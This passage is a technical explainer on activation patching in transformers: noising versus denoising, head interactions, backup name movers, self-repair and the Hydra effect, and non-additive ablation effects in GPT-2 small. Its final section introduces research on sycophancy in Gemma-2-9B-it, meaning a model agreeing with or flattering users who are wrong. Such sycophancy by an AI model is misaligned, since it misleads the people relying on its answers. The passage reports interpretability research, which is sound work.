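- $Y(0,1)$ is the clean run with a corrupted component, as in noising.
- $Y(1,0)$ is the corrupted run with a clean component, as in denoising.
- $Y(0,0)$ is the ordinary corrupted run.

The two effects are:

$$\text{noising effect}=Y(1,1)-Y(0,1),\qquad \text{denoising effect}=Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)$$

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the component's interaction with its bypass:

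$$\mathrm{INT}=Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)-Y(1,0)+Y(0,0)$$

So the noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus this interaction. For the name mover L9H9, the noising effect is 0.294, the denoising effect is 2.575, and the interaction is −2.281. All heads share the ordinary clean and corrupted runs, so measuring the interaction for all 144 heads takes 290 runs per prompt pair.

A positive interaction means the component helps more when the rest of the model is clean. If B is the bypass of A, the AND example gives 2 = 0 + 2 and the OR example gives 0 = 2 − 2. The pairwise interaction $I(A,B)$ uses the same four outputs but has the opposite signs, −2 for AND and +2 for OR.

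The same outputs also account for the whole difference between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)=\text{denoising effect}+\big[Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)\big]+\mathrm{INT}$$

The term in brackets is the effect of restoring only the bypass. In the AND example, restoring either part alone does nothing, so the interaction is the entire effect.

### Two names for the same quantity

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE). Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Researchers in that field define the natural indirect effect in different ways. Judea Pearl's 2001 definition keeps the cause at its baseline value, which corresponds to denoising if the corrupted prompt is the baseline. Tyler VanderWeele, following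 James Robins and Sander Greenland, calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and reserves "natural" for the one that corresponds to noising. Readers who find "NIE" in a paper on circuits therefore need to check which prompt the model was running on.

Neither noising nor denoising measures a component independently of its surroundings, though the word "pure" can suggest that denoising does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the word because denoising holds the bypass at its corrupted value, so only the component's own path carries the change. But the corrupted bypass still influences how later layers respond. One could equally hold the bypass at its clean value and write the denoising effect as the noising effect minus the interaction.

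### How large the interaction can be

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that three things limit the interaction: how far the component's output changes between the prompts, how far the bypass changes, and how curved the rest of the computation is. Write $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ for the two changes, $z'$ for the residual stream in the corrupted run, and $\Psi$ for the function that turns the stream at this point into the logit difference. Then let:

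$$g(s,t)=\Psi(z'+s\,\delta_M+t\,\delta_B)$$

The four runs are the corners of a square, where $s$ and $t$ are each 0 or 1. The noising effect is the change in $g$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1 along the edge $t=1$, and the denoising effect is the same change along the edge $t=0$. Their difference is the integral of the mixed second derivative over the square:

$$\mathrm{INT}=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt=\delta_M^{\top}\bar H\,\delta_B$$

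Here $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram $P$ that connects the four streams. Replacing the average curvature with the largest curvature in $P$ gives an upper bound:

$$|\mathrm{INT}|\le\|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z\in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the role of distance by gradually moving the patched activations of six IOI heads from their clean values to their corrupted ones. The interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts if the average curvature stays about the same.

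The bound explains what makes interactions small, but calculating its value requires knowing the largest curvature. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* makes this criticism and derives a limit on how strongly one attention head can respond to a small change at a single position. The limit held at all twelve places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But it covers only one layer at a time, and according to the paper, multiplying such limits across many layers would probably give a very loose bound.

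### How much the rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used exact patches to rank all the heads of several models, once by noising and once by denoising, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no overall relationship.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
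| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the most useful comparison, because only the corrupted prompt changes. Swapping the names keeps the activations closer together than replacing the names does, and the corrupting and restoring rankings then nearly agree. Prompt similarity isn't the only factor, because with the same kind of corruption, the correlation falls from 0.509 in GPT-2 small to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

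The low correlations may make the practical problem look worse than it is. A rank correlation counts every head equally, and many heads have effects close to zero, so tiny differences can reorder them. For circuit discovery, it matters more whether the heads near the top change places.

The compiled Tracr models show almost none of this disagreement, since 99 of the 129 have essentially no interactions. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output. The interaction can be non-zero when an operation combines the patched variable with another variable that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. Noising and denoising give the same scores in most of these models, so a researcher can't learn from tests on them which direction to use in a real language model.

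### What each ranking misses on IOI

In GPT-2 small, the order changes even among the top heads. The table shows results for some of the IOI heads over 1,000 prompt pairs, where each corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names. The ranks in parentheses order all 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
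| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
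| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

All three name movers have a negative interaction, as do five of the eight backup heads. In a corrupted run, no other head is writing "Mary", so restoring a name mover makes a large difference. In a clean run, other heads also write the name and later components can react to the loss of a name mover, so corrupting one makes less difference. Denoising ranks the four backup heads that behave most like name movers between 4th and 12th, but noising ranks them between 15th and 128th.

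The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have the opposite pattern. Noising places all nine in the top 26, but denoising places only L5H5 there. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so the mechanism these heads belong to has no repetition to act on. Another, simpler obstacle is that the only names the name movers can attend to in the corrupted prompt are "Alice", "Bob" and "Charlie". The restored heads help direct the name movers' attention, but redirecting it can't bring back "Mary".

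The same obstacle applies to the S-inhibition heads, whose denoising effects are between −0.02 and +0.25, compared with noising effects of 0.51 to 1.21. These small denoising effects depend on how the prompt is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted it by swapping a name, restoring the four S-inhibition heads together recovered the whole logit difference. A denoising effect near zero therefore doesn't mean that a head is unimportant, or that its effect would stay near zero with a different corrupted prompt.

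Of the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, 19 rank in the top 26 by noising and 14 by denoising. The two lists together include 23. The other three are the two negative name movers and L11H2, a backup head that lowers the logit difference by favouring the wrong name. All three would rank highly by absolute effect. However, the combined list could include up to 19 heads outside the circuit, so it is better for choosing which heads to examine than for deciding which belong in the circuit.

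The effects also vary widely between prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its average. The averages are still precise with 1,000 pairs, but a researcher who used only a few could get a quite different ranking.

### Cases that are neither AND nor OR

The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads fit the AND pattern well, and L9H9 is close to the OR pattern, but L9H6 fits neither. In an OR arrangement, corrupting one head has no effect because the other is enough. But corrupting L9H6 improves the model's answer by 0.473, even though restoring it in a corrupted run also helps. Ranking heads by noising alone would make this name mover look like one of the most harmful heads in the model.

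The negative name mover L10H7 shows a different problem. Its effect on the answer is:

- −1.25 when everything else is clean
- −0.62 when the S-inhibition head L8H6 is already corrupted
- −1.61 when its entire bypass is corrupted

L10H7 therefore does less harm without L8H6, but more harm when everything that bypasses it is corrupted. Its interaction with the bypass is positive, which would suggest an AND arrangement, but its pairwise interaction with L8H6 is also positive, which is the sign for OR. An induction head such as L5H5 also has a positive interaction with its bypass, but its interaction with L8H6 is negative. The pairwise interaction is positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover.

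The interaction with the bypass combines a head's relationships with many other components into one number, and those relationships can have different signs. A negative value also doesn't show which heads could replace it. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 all have negative interactions, as one would expect of backups, but each has about the same effect whether or not the three name movers are intact. A researcher has to patch a component together with other heads to find out which ones it depends on or can replace.

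## Why can removing an important head change so little?

The three name movers copy the right name to the output, so removing them should badly damage GPT-2 small's performance on indirect object identification (IOI). It doesn't. When Gong and colleagues removed all three at once, the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. (They used a single sentence template, which probably explains why their starting value is lower than the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured.)

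### Removing the name movers as a group

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers with this kind of group knockout. They mean-ablated the three name movers together, then measured every remaining head's direct effect on the logits again. Of the eight heads that passed their 2% cutoff, four attend to "Mary" and copy it, as name movers do. Two attend equally to both names and write both, one attends more to the first "John" and raises that name's logit, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

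Gong and colleagues measured how each head's direct contribution shifts. This contribution is how much the head's output alone adds to the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

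The model loses 2.52 points of direct contribution but only 0.28 points of logit difference. Gong and colleagues attribute the gap to the backup heads, whose contribution roughly triples. But by their figures, the other 133 heads offset slightly more of the loss than the backup heads do, about 1.2 points compared with 1.1. Those 133 include the two negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit in the intact model.

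A further test gave a similar result. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again, but held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model so they couldn't react. The logit difference fell by another 0.57. The backups' reaction clearly matters, but 0.57 is only about a quarter of the 2.2 points the model recovers.

The single effects of these heads give little hint of what they do together:

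| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects are nearly additive within each group, but the two groups interact. Removing the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 points while the name movers are intact, but by 1.02 points after the name movers are removed. The joint effect of all eleven heads is therefore almost twice the sum of their single effects, whereas the effects of a random set of the same size are roughly additive. Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the original logit difference remains, so the model must have other ways of favouring the right name.

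### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a larger model and on a different task. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". They worked with whole attention and MLP layers and measured the importance of each layer in two ways:

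- The direct effect is what the layer's output alone adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with the final normalisation scale held fixed.
- The total effect is how far that logit falls when a researcher resample-ablates the layer and lets all later layers react. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

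To find out what compensated for an ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recomputed the direct effects of all the others. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of attention layer 20 but barely changed those of the other attention layers. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one, though they admit the name is an exaggeration because the compensation is only partial on average.

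They also found that the late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation.

The cause of the Hydra effect remains unclear. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, which would have been the obvious explanation. It is also unclear whether layer 20 restores only the answer's logit or also supplies other information that later layers would have taken from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues point out that distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers together.

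### How later components reduce the loss

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. The term suggests that something takes over the missing component's job, as layer 20 seems to do, but the loss can also shrink when nothing takes over.

One way this happens in IOI is through the negative name movers. In the intact model, the name movers write "Mary" to the residual stream at the final word. The negative heads read this, attend to "Mary" earlier in the sentence, and lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) tested this dependence by replacing what the negative heads receive from the name movers with the corresponding activation from a prompt with three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with the average attention weight on "Mary" higher by only 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

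Removing the name movers also removes the suppression they trigger. If the name movers add 2.5 points to the logit difference and the negative heads then subtract 1.0, removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by only 1.5 points, even though no other head has started copying "Mary". For this to happen, the negative heads must lower "Mary" more than the other name, because a head that pushes both names down equally has little effect on the logit difference.

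It isn't clear how general this is. McDougall and colleagues found one similar head in another small GPT-2 model, trained at Stanford. After they ablated the name movers, this head suppressed the right name less. But in the intact model, it attended equally to the right name and to the second "John", so it doesn't work in quite the same way.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) describe two further mechanisms, one of which they call anti-erasure. Some MLP neurons normally cancel part of what earlier components write, and they cancel less when a researcher removes those components. As with the negative heads, the reduced cancellation offsets part of the loss. The late MLP layers in the Chinchilla model appear to behave this way.

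The other mechanism is the normalisation before the logits, which scales up the remaining components' output when a removal makes the residual stream smaller. Suppose one head adds 1 point towards the right answer, everything else adds 3, and the model divides the total by 10, giving 0.40. Removing the head would lower the result to 0.30 if the model still divided by 10, but only to 0.33 if it now divides by 9, so rescaling offsets a third of the loss. Rescaling only helps when the remaining components favour the right answer, and it makes the result worse when they favour the wrong one.

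Gong and colleagues tested how much rescaling contributes to the backups' growing importance in IOI by repeating the experiment with the normalisation scales fixed at their values from the intact model. The backups' effects still grew by about 81% as much as before, so most of the growth doesn't come from rescaling.

### A test that misses causes with a substitute

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that redundancy exposes a problem with the account of causation behind single-component experiments. The argument has five steps:

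1. Researchers who remove a component and measure the change in the output rely on a counterfactual account of causation. In the version of the philosopher David Lewis, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause does and would not have happened without it.
2. An event can have several causes that are each sufficient. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters.
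3. Without Suzy's rock, the bottle would still have shattered, and the same is true of Billy's. By the test in step 1, the shattering depended on neither rock, although the rocks plainly broke the bottle.
4. Neural networks contain many components with similar effects. Researchers can often remove large parts of a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance.
5. A search that removes one component at a time will therefore miss causes that have a substitute, and researchers won't know how many they have missed or of what kind.

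In the bottle example, both causes act at once, which philosophers call overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first instead, Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. This is preemption, and Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples.

In cases of preemption, a single ablation detects the active component only to the extent that the substitute fails to compensate for its removal. If the substitute were perfect, removing the active component would change nothing, and the test would miss both. Mueller's claim that single ablations find the active cause and miss only the substitute is therefore too strong. In IOI, corrupting the name mover L9H9 lowers the score by 0.294 points, and corrupting L9H6 improves the answer. Wang and colleagues identified the name movers by their direct effects on the logits, which exclude the effects of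 changes in other heads.

Preemption is the easier of the two problems because researchers can remove the components they already know and look for new ones, as Wang and colleagues did. With overdetermination, they have no known component to start from, and Mueller suspects they will have to search over sets of components. Restoring components in a corrupted run also helps, because patching in that direction reveals OR gates.

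How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects often add, so each can be detected separately. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since found a partial overlap in GPT-2 small, on a task that requires choosing a later year. Ablating the second MLP layer (MLP1) lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the third (MLP2) lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. But both layers have large individual effects, so testing them one at a time would find them.

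Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter, even when there are many to search, because the omissions may not be random. If models store some types of information more redundantly than others, single-component searches will consistently under-report those types. Components influence the output by degrees, so removing one that has a substitute should usually still change the output slightly. Mueller accepts that this makes partial causes easier to handle, but notes that researchers then apply a cutoff, which turns the degrees back into a yes or no. This seems right, and the 2% threshold for backup heads is an example.

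### What a small single effect does measure

A single effect correctly measures how much the output changes when a researcher alters one component and lets the rest of the model respond, even if another component can substitute for the altered one. An engineer who wants to know whether deleting L9H9 would stop GPT-2 small from doing IOI needs this number, and a small value correctly indicates that it wouldn't. But a small value doesn't show that the intact model makes no use of the head.

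Mueller reaches a similar position after considering other theories of causation, such as those based on regular patterns of events, and finding that causes are hard to distinguish from correlations under them. Researchers can set any activation in a neural network to any value, so counterfactual tests remain the most practical option, provided that researchers interpret the results correctly.

Another reason a component can be important to the computation and have almost no effect on the output is that counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Likewise, one component may strongly affect a second, which may strongly affect the output, yet removing the first changes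 the output very little.

Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small openly available model. Earlier researchers had studied how it continues numbered lists in terms of features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separately trained network extracts. They found an important feature in layer 3 but no earlier features that led to it. Mueller reran their method, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the logits, and found a chain of earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, and then to increasing sequences. The original search missed these features because their effects on the final answer were too small.

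### Scoring each head with and without the name movers

Gong and colleagues turned the group knockout into a general method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx). The researcher first chooses a primary set $S$, which for IOI is the three name movers. For every other head $u$, the procedure is:

1. Ablate $u$ in the intact model and record the change in every logit.
2. Restore $u$, ablate all of $S$, and record the logits as a new baseline.
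3. Ablate $u$ as well as $S$, and record the change from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

The heads with the largest growth come first in the ranking. To measure the size of a change, Gong and colleagues weight each token by its probability in the intact model. Writing $d_t$ for the change in the logit of token $t$ and $p_t$ for that probability:

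$$V(d)=\sum_t p_t\,(d_t-\bar d)^2,\qquad \bar d=\sum_t p_t\,d_t$$

This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. It is zero when all the logits move by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With $d_u$ for the change in step 1 and $d_{u\mid S}$ for the change in step 3, the score is:

$$\text{growth}(u)=V(d_{u\mid S})-V(d_u)$$

averaged over prompts. A head with a size of 0.01 in the intact model and 0.09 after the removal scores 0.08. A head with a size of 0.50 in both cases scores zero, however important it is.

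The method doesn't require the right answer to any prompt. It takes about twice as many runs as ordinary single ablation, and it finished in less than six seconds on GPT-2 small and about six minutes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### How well does it find the backups?

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx ranks the eight known backups above the other 133 candidates. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen candidate from the other 133. A random ranking scores 0.5.

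| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop, the best of the attribution methods tested on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |

The subtraction makes a large difference because many heads have big effects whether or not the name movers are present. Despite the high AUC, only four of the top eight heads are known backups, and six of the top 20 are.

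The result depends on which heads the researcher removes. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in their depth in the model and in how much removing them damaged task performance and changed the output. With these sets in place of the name movers, the AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. So removing three other heads doesn't reveal the backups, even when it does similar damage.

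The test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name movers, so Gong and colleagues built a second reference set without removing anything. Its five heads attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Three of them are also on Wang and colleagues' list. CoAx scored 0.983 on this set, and single ablation scored 0.444.

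But simpler scores do nearly as well or better. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" at the final word gives an AUC of 0.96 on the original eight without any ablation, though the researcher has to know how name movers behave. Ranking them by how closely the size of their outputs rises and falls with that of the name movers gives 0.93. Certain scores from the intact model still can't detect a perfectly dormant backup, as Gong and colleagues proved, but other measurements can help identify real backups.

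### Does it complete the circuit?

Gong and colleagues also ran a version of Wang and colleagues' completeness test. They removed the name movers from both the full model and a circuit, and compared how much performance each lost. Lower values mean the two losses are closer.

| Circuit | Difference from the full model |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.474 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.499 |
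| With Wang and colleagues' backups | 0.300 |
| With the top eight from CoAx | 0.236 |
| With the eight largest effects after the removal | 0.181 |

CoAx improves the circuit considerably and outperforms the documented backups. But the simpler ranking that leaves out the subtraction gives the best result, although it is much worse at finding those backups.

Gong and colleagues respond that a circuit can match the size of the model's loss without containing the right heads. They therefore removed the name movers together with each method's eight heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers together with the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average for CoAx and 1.71 apart for the simpler ranking. The gap for CoAx is large, although they describe it as a close match, because the documented removal lowers the logit difference by only 1.30, and random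 heads gave a gap of 1.24. CoAx does better when they compare the full output probabilities, with a distance of 0.17, while the simpler ranking and random heads are both at about 0.47.

### Beyond the known backups

Only GPT-2 small's IOI circuit has documented backups to check against. For other cases, Gong and colleagues measured how much each head contributes to self-repair. They removed the primary set, held the head at its output from the intact model, and recorded the additional loss. They tested four primary sets in GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads), with three prompt forms for each.

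The rank correlation between CoAx scores and measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but its mean was only 0.123. The means for the four sets ranged from 0.030 for the duplicate token heads to 0.204 for the name movers. This is evidence of some relationship, but the ranking is of very limited use for identifying which heads carry the repair.

The method did better at picking groups of heads in eight other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Gong and colleagues took each model's top four induction heads as the primary set, then removed ten more heads selected by CoAx and measured how much worse the model predicted repeated tokens. Removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models. But removing the ten heads selected by ordinary single ablation did even more damage in three of the eight, and attribution patching with GradDrop did slightly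 better than CoAx on average across model families. Finding heads whose removal does a lot of damage is also easier than identifying backups.

With CoAx, the analyst also has to supply the primary set. The set needn't be complete, since one name mover is enough for an AUC of 0.94. Wrongly included heads matter more than missing ones, and adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.74. For a behaviour that nobody has studied, the analyst would probably choose the primary set from a ranking of single effects, which can place a name mover near the bottom.

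### Backups that don't become more important

The term "backup name mover" suggests that the heads most like name movers take over when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup's noising effect before and after patching all three name movers with activations from the corrupted prompt.

| Head | Behaves like a name mover | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers patched |
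|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Yes | +0.113 | +0.098 |
| L10H1 | Yes | +0.110 | +0.127 |
| L9H0 | Yes | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L10H6 | Yes | +0.177 | +0.274 |
| L10H2 | No | +0.052 | +0.312 |
| L11H9 | No | +0.045 | +0.111 |
| L9H7 | No | +0.336 | +0.364 |
| L11H2 | No | −0.359 | +0.237 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers barely change. The largest gain, more than half of the total increase across the eight heads, comes from L11H2, which pushes the output towards the wrong name in the intact model and towards the right one after the patch. This uneven growth may be one reason that CoAx places only four of the eight at the top of its ranking, since a score based on growth should be low for heads that don't grow.

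These results seem to conflict with the finding that the backups' direct contributions triple. Part of the explanation may be that the backups can also compensate for one another, so removing L10H10 alone still changes little after the name movers are gone. Gong and colleagues' data partly fit this explanation. With the name movers removed, the separate effects of the eight backups add up to about 0.82, while removing all eight together has an effect of 1.02. They also used zero ablation instead of patching, which could account for some of the disagreement.

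When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch the name movers, the effect of the negative name mover L10H7 goes from −1.25 to +0.27. This change of 1.52 is larger than the combined change of 1.06 for all eight backups. An interaction has the same size whichever component is patched first, so the effect of patching the name movers would be 1.52 larger if L10H7 were already patched. CoAx would probably rank this head low, because its effect shrinks in magnitude when the name movers are patched. To explain why removing the name movers changes so little, a researcher has to look for effects that shrink or change sign as well as effects that grow.

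## How far off are predictions from single effects in real models?

Adding up single effects sometimes predicts a group's joint effect to within a few per cent, but it can also get the sign wrong. Few comparisons have been published, mostly on GPT-2 small, so there is no established typical error.

### Heads that look dispensable one at a time

In 2019, Michel and colleagues zeroed the output of each of BERT's 144 attention heads, one at a time. In most cases, performance changed little. That same year, Voita and colleagues gave each head a trainable on-off switch and added a penalty that pushed the model to rely on fewer heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review both studies in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that models can lose a majority of their heads without a catastrophic fall in performance.

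A model still needs some of its attention heads, though, because no other component moves information between positions. If most single effects are close to zero, their sum will probably be much smaller than the damage from removing every head.

Voita and colleagues train their switches together, so whether one head stays on depends on which others do. Kadem and Zheng point out that a well-known test of explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in 2020, does not account for this dependence. An explanation passes the test if removing the parts it identifies as important hurts performance and removing the other parts does not. The results can therefore be misleading when heads are redundant.

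### Windows of layers

In their study of factual recall, Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring such a window with the sum of the effects of restoring each of its layers separately. The windows gave a more pronounced peak than the sums, so the layers' effects did not add.

Some of the difference may come from the output measure, since a combined intervention can change probability by more than the sum of the single effects when the right answer starts out unlikely. Whatever the cause, a sharp peak for a window of layers doesn't show that any one layer in it has a large effect.

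### Removing the whole IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched three large groups of heads in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), using the same 1,000 prompt pairs as for their single-head scores. They replaced each head's output at every position with its output on the matched prompt, which contains three unrelated names.

| Heads patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
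| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Patching all 144 heads does less damage than patching 26 of them. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result isn't due to a few unusual prompts. The effects of the two groups add up to about 6.2, and the interaction between them is −2.52.

The logit differences that remain make this easier to follow. Suppose the clean value is 3.56, as Wang and colleagues measured on similar prompts:

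- With only the outside heads patched, about 2.1 remains, and the model still prefers "Mary".
- With only the circuit patched, the value is about −1.2, and the model prefers "John".
- With every head patched, it is about −0.1, and the model has almost no preference.

Patching the outside heads therefore lowers the model's score by 1.44 points when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 points when the circuit is already patched. The cause of this reversal is unclear. One simple explanation would be that the outside heads both pass useful information to the circuit's heads and push the output slightly towards "John", perhaps because that name occurs twice. Patching the circuit holds its heads' outputs fixed, so the useful information can no longer reach the answer through them and only the push towards "John" is left.

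The 1.44 is also the circuit's faithfulness gap, which is how much the model loses when only the circuit keeps its normal outputs. Wang and colleagues, who used mean ablation, found a gap of only 0.46. The larger gap suggests that some of the outside heads belong in the circuit. But adding them to a circuit that lacks some of the original 26 heads could make that circuit worse.

### A modest total error that hides large ones

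The single effects of the 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66, which is 19% more than their joint effect of 4.75. That error doesn't seem bad for a group of this size, but the contributions of the different kinds of head suggest that it is small partly by luck.

| Heads | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|
| Four S-inhibition heads | +3.67 |
| Nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | +3.42 |
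| Three name movers and eight backups | +0.65 |
| Two negative name movers | −2.08 |
| All 26 | +5.66 |

The first two rows add up to 7.09, about twice the model's entire preference for the right name. These 13 heads work in series, with nine of them feeding into the four S-inhibition heads, so the sum counts much of the loss more than once.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found 36 negative interactions between an S-inhibition head and one of its nine suppliers, which total −3.49. The eight positive interactions between an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover total +2.62. Together, these 44 interactions sum to −0.87, close to the −0.91 difference between the whole circuit's joint effect and the sum of its heads' single effects. The match may be a coincidence, because it requires the interactions in the circuit's other 281 pairs and many larger groups to cancel almost exactly.

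The S-inhibition head L8H6 has a single effect of 1.21 and the strongest interactions of both kinds. The table shows how the effects of some other heads change once L8H6 is patched.

| Head | Effect with L8H6 intact | Effect with L8H6 patched |
|---|---|---|
| L5H5 (induction) | +1.08 | +0.58 |
| L6H9 (induction) | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| L3H0 (duplicate token) | +0.54 | +0.38 |
| L10H7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | −0.62 |
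| L11H10 (negative name mover) | −0.83 | −0.41 |

All five effects move towards zero, but the sum can be either too high or too low. For L8H6 and L5H5, the sum is 2.30 and the joint effect is 1.79, so addition predicts too much damage. For L8H6 and L10H7, the sum is −0.04, so addition predicts almost no change, but patching both lowers the logit difference by 0.60. Without L8H6, the name movers probably copy the right name less, so L10H7 has less to suppress and patching it helps less.

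Interactions between MLP layers can also be positive or negative. On the task of choosing a later year, Hanna and colleagues described most of the early MLP layers in GPT-2 small as a chain, in which each layer relies on those before it. The first layer, MLP0, fits this description, with interactions of −0.29, −0.39 and −0.36 with the next three. But MLP2 partly overlaps with MLP1 and has an interaction of +0.13 with MLP3. The signs are the same whether Vaidyanathan and colleagues use mean ablation or patch from individual corrupted prompts.

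The next table lists comparisons from GPT-2 small, all measured in logit difference. The sizes aren't strictly comparable across rows because the tasks, prompts and ablations vary.

| Components | Task | Ablation | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | The sum is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H6 and L5H5 | IOI | Corrupted prompt | 2.30 | 1.79 | Too high |
| L7H3 and L2H2 | IOI | Corrupted prompt | 0.56 | 0.56 | About right |
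| L8H6 and L11H10 | IOI | Corrupted prompt | 0.39 | 0.81 | Too low |
| L8H6 and L10H7 | IOI | Corrupted prompt | −0.04 | 0.60 | Too low, with the wrong sign |
| All 26 circuit heads | IOI | Corrupted prompt | 5.66 | 4.75 | Too high |
| Name movers and backups | IOI, one template | Zero | 0.67 | 1.30 | Too low |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | Later year | Mean | 0.89 | 1.11 | Too low |

### Sycophancy, and why its ratios are hard to read

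Comparisons in larger models often use other output measures. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy in the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B-it. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They told the model to play one of three characters: someone who agrees out of warmth, someone who flatters people to win approval, or someone who gives in to avoid conflict. They ablated important heads separately and together, and measured the change in next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same.

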